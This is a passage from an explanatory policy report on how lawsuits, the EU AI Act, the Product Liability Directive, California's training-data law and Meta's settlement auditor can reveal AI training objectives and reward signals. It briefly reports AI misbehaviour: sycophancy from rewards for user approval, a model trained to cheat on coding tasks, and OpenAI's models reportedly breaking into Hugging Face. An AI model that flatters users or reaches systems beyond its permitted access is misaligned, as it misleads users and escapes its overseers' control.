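| Raine v. OpenAI | August 2025 | None known | Over 15 months so far | Undecided |

Some of these dates depend on what counts as a large release. The table leaves out TikTok because Kentucky's faulty redactions accidentally made the company's records public. Among the five cases with a release, the median delay is 33 months.

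If someone had sued over ChatGPT's flattering update on the day OpenAI began withdrawing it, in late April 2025, and the case had moved at the median pace, the public would see the first records in January 2028. OpenAI released GPT-5 less than four months after the update, and by early 2026 it was retiring GPT-4o, the model it had updated. The records would describe a model that had been gone for about two years.

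Documents disclosed years later might still be useful, because companies keep training methods for longer than they keep models, and a habit such as mentioning goblins can pass from one model to the next. A reward similar to one that caused trouble in 2025 could be in use in 2028. People may also make different decisions if they believe that a court will one day read their messages. But discovery is far too slow to warn users about a model they are talking to now.

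Investigators can be quicker than litigation discovery. California was when it asked about OpenAI's test agents, but within four months it had received only a count of incidents and very few internal records.

### Who can sue, and what a settlement ends

A federal court will hear a case only from someone who has suffered a concrete injury, and state courts usually require something similar. This requirement is easy to meet for a death or a copied book, but it works poorly for small harms spread over many people. If a chatbot's flattery leads a million users to make slightly worse decisions, each has lost too little to justify hiring a lawyer, and most will never know they were harmed. They could in principle join a class action, but many companies' terms of service send disputes to private arbitration, where discovery is narrower and the case file is not public.

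Time limits are another difficulty. Musk had lawyers, money and a personal connection to OpenAI, and the jury still found that he had waited too long to sue. In many states, the time limit begins only when a person discovers the injury or should have discovered it. That helps someone who had no way to know about a reward signal, but the parties may then argue at length about what that person should have noticed.

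State attorneys general fill much of this gap. They can enforce consumer protection laws without finding an individual victim, but they have limited staff and many other priorities. Several are elected, so they may prefer cases about children to cases about adults who received bad business advice.

A settlement can end a case just as it becomes informative, as when Meta settled with the states before Zuckerberg testified. Settlement terms can also be secret. In a separate case about the use of ChatGPT in Apple's devices, a Texas federal court refused to let OpenAI, a defendant in the suit, see the terms on which Musk's SpaceXAI had settled with Apple, according to Law360's *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms*.

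Settlements have advantages too. Teenagers on Instagram may get a default time limit years sooner than if Meta had appealed a judgment. Exhibits already public stay public, and when thousands of similar suits remain, as they do against Meta, other plaintiffs can use the same documents at their own trials. Oversight suffers most when a company settles the only case of its kind before anyone has filed the records in court.

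### What selected exhibits leave out

The plaintiffs' choice of exhibits can mislead even when every quotation is accurate. Suppose a company's employees wrote 10,000 messages about a reward signal and 100 of them sound alarming. The plaintiffs could fill a long brief with those 100, and a reader would have no way to learn about the other 9,900.

Early reports about Brockman's diary show how this can affect expectations. In January, Swift's *Diary of OpenAI co-founder threatens trouble in looming US trial against Musk* (2026) said the unsealed passages looked like a major problem for OpenAI. In May, after two weeks of testimony, Bloomberg Government's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) could not point to a "smoking-gun document". The diary was the same, but by then the jurors had also heard from the people involved. Musk's side called it a diary, while others called it personal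 notes.

The usual remedy is for the defendant to supply the context. Under Rule 106 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, if one side introduces part of a document, the other can have the rest introduced at the same time if fairness requires it. This works at trial, where both sides are present, but it is much less help to someone who reads a quotation in a complaint while the rest of the document is under seal.

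Records of training settings are less open to this kind of selection. A configuration file lists every reward signal and its weight, so a lawyer who produces the whole file cannot leave out the inconvenient ones. An expert can also draw a random sample of preference data or chat logs, as the parties tried to do with OpenAI's 20 million conversations, instead of hunting for the worst examples. Evidence about what a company rewarded could therefore be more reliable than evidence about what its employees thought.

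### Whether courts can understand training evidence

Judges and jurors seldom know any machine learning, and the two sides pay the experts who explain it to them. Judge Mehta's detailed account of Google's ranking data suggests that a judge can understand the technology if the parties have reasons to explain their systems. But he had two long trials, no jury, and computer scientists testifying for both sides.

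Jurors face a harder task in an injury case, though they may not need to follow the mathematics. Suppose a company tested two versions of a chatbot, found that one flattered users in 12% of test conversations and the other in 30%, and released the second because people came back to it more often. Most jurors could understand that comparison and judge whether the company had been careless. They would find it much harder to decide whether the change in the training reward had caused the difference, or whether the tests resembled real conversations. If the experts disagreed, jurors might believe whichever expert spoke better.

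A federal judge can appoint a neutral expert under Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, but judges rarely do. The expert could run both versions on the same prompts and report the results to the court, which would resolve at least some of the disagreement. Hindsight would still be a problem, because jurors in these cases know from the first day that someone died, and a risk that looked small to an engineer at the time may look obvious to them.

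Courts also answer only the question in front of them. A jury can decide that a company was negligent without saying what it should have done. An engineer at another company who read the Los Angeles verdict would learn that an addictive design can be expensive, but not which number in the training objective to change.

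## Disclosure that does not depend on a lawsuit

Regulators can try to find that number without waiting for a verdict. The European Union requires developers of large AI models to write down what they train those models to optimise, and since August 2026 its officials have been able to fine companies that refuse to disclose this. California makes developers publish facts about their training data, and Meta has agreed to let an auditor read some of its internal documents. These routes can be faster than discovery, but they rarely uncover the messages in which employees argued over a decision.

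### What the EU makes developers write down

The EU AI Act requires companies that offer "general-purpose" AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, to write technical documentation for them. The Act's *Annex XI* lists what the documentation must include, such as the training methods, the key design choices with "the rationale and assumptions made", and "what the model is designed to optimise for". If a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, a category meant for the most capable models, the company must also describe the model's evaluations and, where applicable, its "alignment and fine-tuning", the stage at which developers use preference data and reward signals.

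A file that gave both an objective and the reasons for it would be better than the TikTok disclosures, which never paired the ranking formula with its rationale.

However, the annex is vague. It requires the information only "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model", and it does not mention reward signals, their weights or the alternatives a company rejected. A developer could write that it trained the model to predict text and then to give answers that people and AI judges rate as helpful, honest and safe. That description fits most chatbots, and it would fit the invented chatbot that assessed a business plan whether the weight on thumbs-up clicks was 0.2 or 0.5, even though one setting favoured candour and the other flattery.

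An official might argue that another phrase in the annex, "the relevance of the different parameters", covers reward weights. But the annex also requires the "number of parameters", and there "parameters" has its machine learning meaning, the adjustable numbers inside the model. A company could reasonably reply that it means the same in both places.

The European Commission (2025) also published a voluntary Code of Practice, whose signatories promise to keep their documentation up to date. The code supplies a standard form that lists the required items and marks which are for regulators and which are for companies that build on the model. Signatories also agree to keep earlier versions of the form for ten years after a model's release. This may be the code's most useful addition, since an American company that expects no lawsuit can lawfully overwrite its old reward settings. But the form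 contains only the company's description of its training, not the settings themselves.

### Who can read the EU documentation

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the company keeps the Annex XI file and gives it on request to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for these models. The law firm Taylor Wessing notes that national authorities can also obtain it. Companies that build products on the model receive separate information under the European Commission's *Annex XII*, mainly about what the model can do and how to integrate it. The public has no right to see the Annex XI file.

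The public does get a summary of the training data. OpenAI's seven-page *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) discloses that the company used more than 10 trillion tokens (words and parts of words) of text, and that it may train on people's conversations with ChatGPT. It also mentions hiring professionals to create examples of office work. The phrase "training objectives" appears once, in a passage about artificial examples for subjects where ordinary data is scarce. A reader cannot tell from the summary whether OpenAI rewarded the model for thumbs-up clicks.

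### Enforcement since August 2026

The duty to write the documentation began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it for another year. The AI Office can now request documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and require a company to reduce a risk. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the AI Office's powers as escalating steps, starting with a request for documents. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

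The office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained these powers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In the lawsuits, the median wait for internal records to become public was 33 months. Speed is the EU's clearest advantage. An official can ask about a model while people are still using it, without having to show that it hurt anyone.

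Much depends on whether officials press for detail. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the European Commission calls informal technical talks with developers its "first tool of choice" and that the office's evaluation unit has only 36 staff. A Chinese business news report, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), says that Brando Benifei, who led work on the Act in the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned from a company blog post that OpenAI's models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. The report also describes a confidential channel for whistleblowers. An engineer who knew that a company had left an important reward signal out of its documentation could report the omission there, and the office would then know what to ask for.

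The Act's documentation duty would not have covered ChatGPT's flattering update, which was released before the duty began. Developers have until August 2027 to document models that were on the market before August 2025, and OpenAI began retiring GPT-4o long before that deadline. It is also unclear whether a company would have to revise its documentation after adding one reward signal to an existing model's training.

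### Evidence under the revised Product Liability Directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, makes a company's records easier to get, though only through a lawsuit. Many European countries have nothing like American discovery, so an injured person there has often had to prove a defect without seeing the manufacturer's files. The directive treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

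Under Article 9, the claimant must first present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The court can then order the company to disclose relevant evidence it holds, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The court must consider the company's interest in protecting trade secrets and may limit who sees them. It can also require the company to present the evidence in an easily understood form, which could matter a great deal if the evidence is a configuration file.

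If the company fails to disclose the evidence, Article 10 requires the court to presume that the product was defective, though the company can try to rebut the presumption. An American judge can reach a similar result under Rule 37 when a party disobeys a discovery order, but the judge can choose among penalties, so the consequence is less predictable than under the directive.

The presumption helps the claimant more than it helps the public. A developer determined to keep its reward settings secret could accept the presumption and argue instead that the defect did not cause the injury. The claimant might still win compensation without anyone outside the company learning what it had rewarded. The directive also eases the burden of proving a defect or causation when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, provided the claimant shows that the defect or causal link is likely.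 This gives claimants less need to obtain the records.

The directive covers death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm. A European family in the Raines' position could use it in a claim over a newly released chatbot, but a newspaper suing over copied articles could not. Claims over GPT-4o as it was in 2025 fall under the 1985 directive, which did not clearly cover software. A model substantially updated after the December date can count as a new product, so a company could not avoid the new rules indefinitely by updating an old model.

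Each member state must write these rules into its own law by 9 December. Until it does, one private party generally cannot enforce the directive against another. In a country that misses the deadline, a claimant would have to rely mainly on existing national law, so a chatbot's users in two neighbouring countries could have quite different chances of seeing the same records.

### California's training-data law

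California's AB 2013 has applied since 1 January 2026. Before a developer offers a generative AI system to Californians, it must publish a "high-level summary" of the data it used. *Civil Code section 3111* lists 12 topics, including the sources of the data, whether the developer bought it, and how the data furthers the system's purpose. For datasets with labels, the developer must describe "the types of labels used". A rater's choice between two answers is a kind of label, so the law arguably covers preference data. But it does not require a developer to disclose how it turned those choices into a reward.

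The early disclosures are too general to show much. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all of the company's systems in five short paragraphs. It mentions human trainers once, among the people who "provide or generate" information, and does not mention labels. Anthropic's version is more structured, but the law firm Goodwin (2026) found that neither company names a specific dataset.

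The state may decide that these summaries are enough. Sokhansanj (2026) writes in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* that the law sets no standard for how detailed they must be and has no penalty of its own. To enforce it, the attorney general would probably have to sue under California's general law against unfair competition.

### xAI's constitutional challenge

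Elon Musk's AI company xAI, now called SpaceXAI, sued California over its training data law on 29 December 2025 and posted a brief disclosure the next day. The company argued that its training datasets were trade secrets, "valuable precisely because they are not public" (complaint quoted in Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law*, 2025). It also argued that the law took its property without compensation, forced it to speak, and was too vague to follow.

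On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. PPC Land (2026) sets out his reasoning on each claim. On trade secrets, he found that xAI had described the AI industry in general without showing that its own datasets were unusual. On vagueness, he observed that xAI had used "dataset", the word it called unclear, throughout its complaint. The free speech claim was the strongest. Bernal treated the summaries as commercial speech, because they help people choose between products, and so applied a test of medium strictness. He found that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing" (quoted in MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law*, 2026), but that was not enough to block the law.

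After the trade-secret ruling, xAI would have to describe a secret to the court in some detail to prove that a summary would destroy it, though it could ask to do so under seal.

The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and had not ruled ten days later, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. California's law remains in force for now. Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where its power to demand such information would end. The question is fair because the argument that buyers need facts about training data would apply at least as well to facts about rewards.

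The appeal could affect more than data summaries. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that lawyers worry a broad free speech ruling for xAI would endanger the disclosure rules in newer AI laws in California, New York and Illinois. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer whose group supports California in the case, expects the state to win.

Bernal also distinguished between making a company inform the public and making it report to the government. Under the precedent he applied, a requirement to inform the public generally faces the strictest test unless it concerns commercial speech. A law requiring developers to give their reward weights to a regulator in confidence might therefore be easier to defend than one requiring them to publish the weights. Sokhansanj similarly argues that the owner of a trade secret loses less when only officials see it.

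### The frontier-model laws

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover the most powerful models and mainly address catastrophic risks, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon. Large developers must publish their plans for managing those risks and report serious safety incidents to the state. Neither law appears to require a company to disclose its training objectives or reward signals.

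A developer might still discuss rewards in its plan, for example if it thought a model trained to cheat on programming tasks could become dangerous in other ways. A reward that encouraged flattery would normally fall outside the plan, even if flattery contributed to individual deaths. SB 53 also lets developers redact trade secrets from what they publish, according to Sokhansanj, so a company that described its rewards could still withhold their weights.

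### The auditor in Meta's settlement

Meta's August 2026 settlement with the states created an ongoing source of records about one company, because some of the design changes in it require Meta to measure and explain its choices. By late December 2026, for example, Instagram and Facebook must interrupt teenagers after 60 and 90 minutes of use in a day, and show a notice after 15 minutes of continuous use. PPC Land (2026) reports from the court documents that Meta must give an independent auditor data on how these pauses perform among teenagers who use the apps heavily. To be presumed compliant, Meta must assess the pauses and then either improve them or document why it declined.

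The settlement gives Meta a strong incentive to write down its reasons when it makes a decision and show them to someone outside the company. This is an improvement on "Take a Break", where Meta's reasons took about five years to reach the public.

Meta and a committee of up to six attorney general offices had until 26 October to choose the auditor, whom Meta pays. The auditor can see raw data, internal documents and communications, and can interview employees. Meta may withhold privileged material but must describe what it withheld and why. The auditor reports to the states' committee and can take concerns to it directly. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) notes that most of the auditor's recommendations are "non-binding". But if the auditor finds a material weakness, Meta must prepare a plan to correct it and get the auditor's approval.

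The auditor may access only material reasonably relevant to whether Meta is carrying out the agreed changes. The settlement has no rule about what the ranking system may maximise, so Meta could object to a request for its ranking weights. By contrast, the committee overseeing Google's data sharing has express access to source code and algorithms.

This restriction could matter soon. Videos of at least 22 minutes don't count towards the two-hour daily limit for teenagers, so a teenager who has spent two hours on Reels can still watch a 25-minute video. PPC Land points out that this gives Meta an incentive to steer teenagers toward longer videos. Meta may not recommend a long video when a teenager reaches the limit, but if it raised the weight on long videos throughout the feed, teenagers could spend more time on Instagram without breaking the limit. The auditor might notice the extra minutes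 but still have trouble getting the weight that produced them.

The public will see less than the auditor, who must publish a summary of each final report but leave out confidential material. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states would apparently have to keep the full reports confidential. Each report covers four quarters, and drafting and comments can take up to 90 more days. If the first period starts with the auditor's term in late October 2026, the first summary will appear around January 2028. Meta has announced a research foundation that would study data from consenting users, but PPC Land found no mention of it in the agreement, so the states cannot use the agreement to enforce that promise.

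### How the routes compare

| Route | When it can produce records | What it reaches about training objectives | Who sees the records | If the company refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US discovery | Often two or three years after the complaint, for the public | Weights, test results and messages, if relevant to the claim | The other side, and the public if a court unseals them | Court orders and penalties |
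| EU AI Act documentation | On request, without a lawsuit | The company's own account of the objective and its reasons | The AI Office and national authorities | Fines |
| EU Product Liability Directive | After a claimant presents a plausible case | Whatever evidence the court finds relevant and proportionate | The parties, with protection for trade secrets | The court presumes a defect |
| California's training-data law | Before release | General types of data and labels | Everyone | Probably a suit by the state |
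| Frontier-model laws | Around a release or after an incident | Little or nothing | The public, with redactions, and state officials | Civil penalties |
| Meta's auditor | Yearly, from about January 2028 | Records relevant to the agreed design changes | The auditor and the states, with a public summary | Dispute resolution, then the court |

The AI Office has the best combination of speed and legal power. It could learn much more about how a company chose its training objectives if it treated the Annex XI file as a starting point and asked for the reward weights, comparisons of training runs and launch review behind it. The Act lets the office request further information it needs to assess compliance, though a company might dispute how much of this the office needs.

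The file could also help in American courts. Confidentiality rules restrict what officials may do with it, but the company has its own copy, which a plaintiff could request by name because EU law requires the file to exist. Companies' lawyers know this and have every reason to disclose as little in it as the Act permits. Even so, the file would commit the company to a description of its objective on a particular date. If the configuration file from the same month contained a large reward for return visits that the company had left out of the EU file, a lawyer in a deception case could show a jury both documents.
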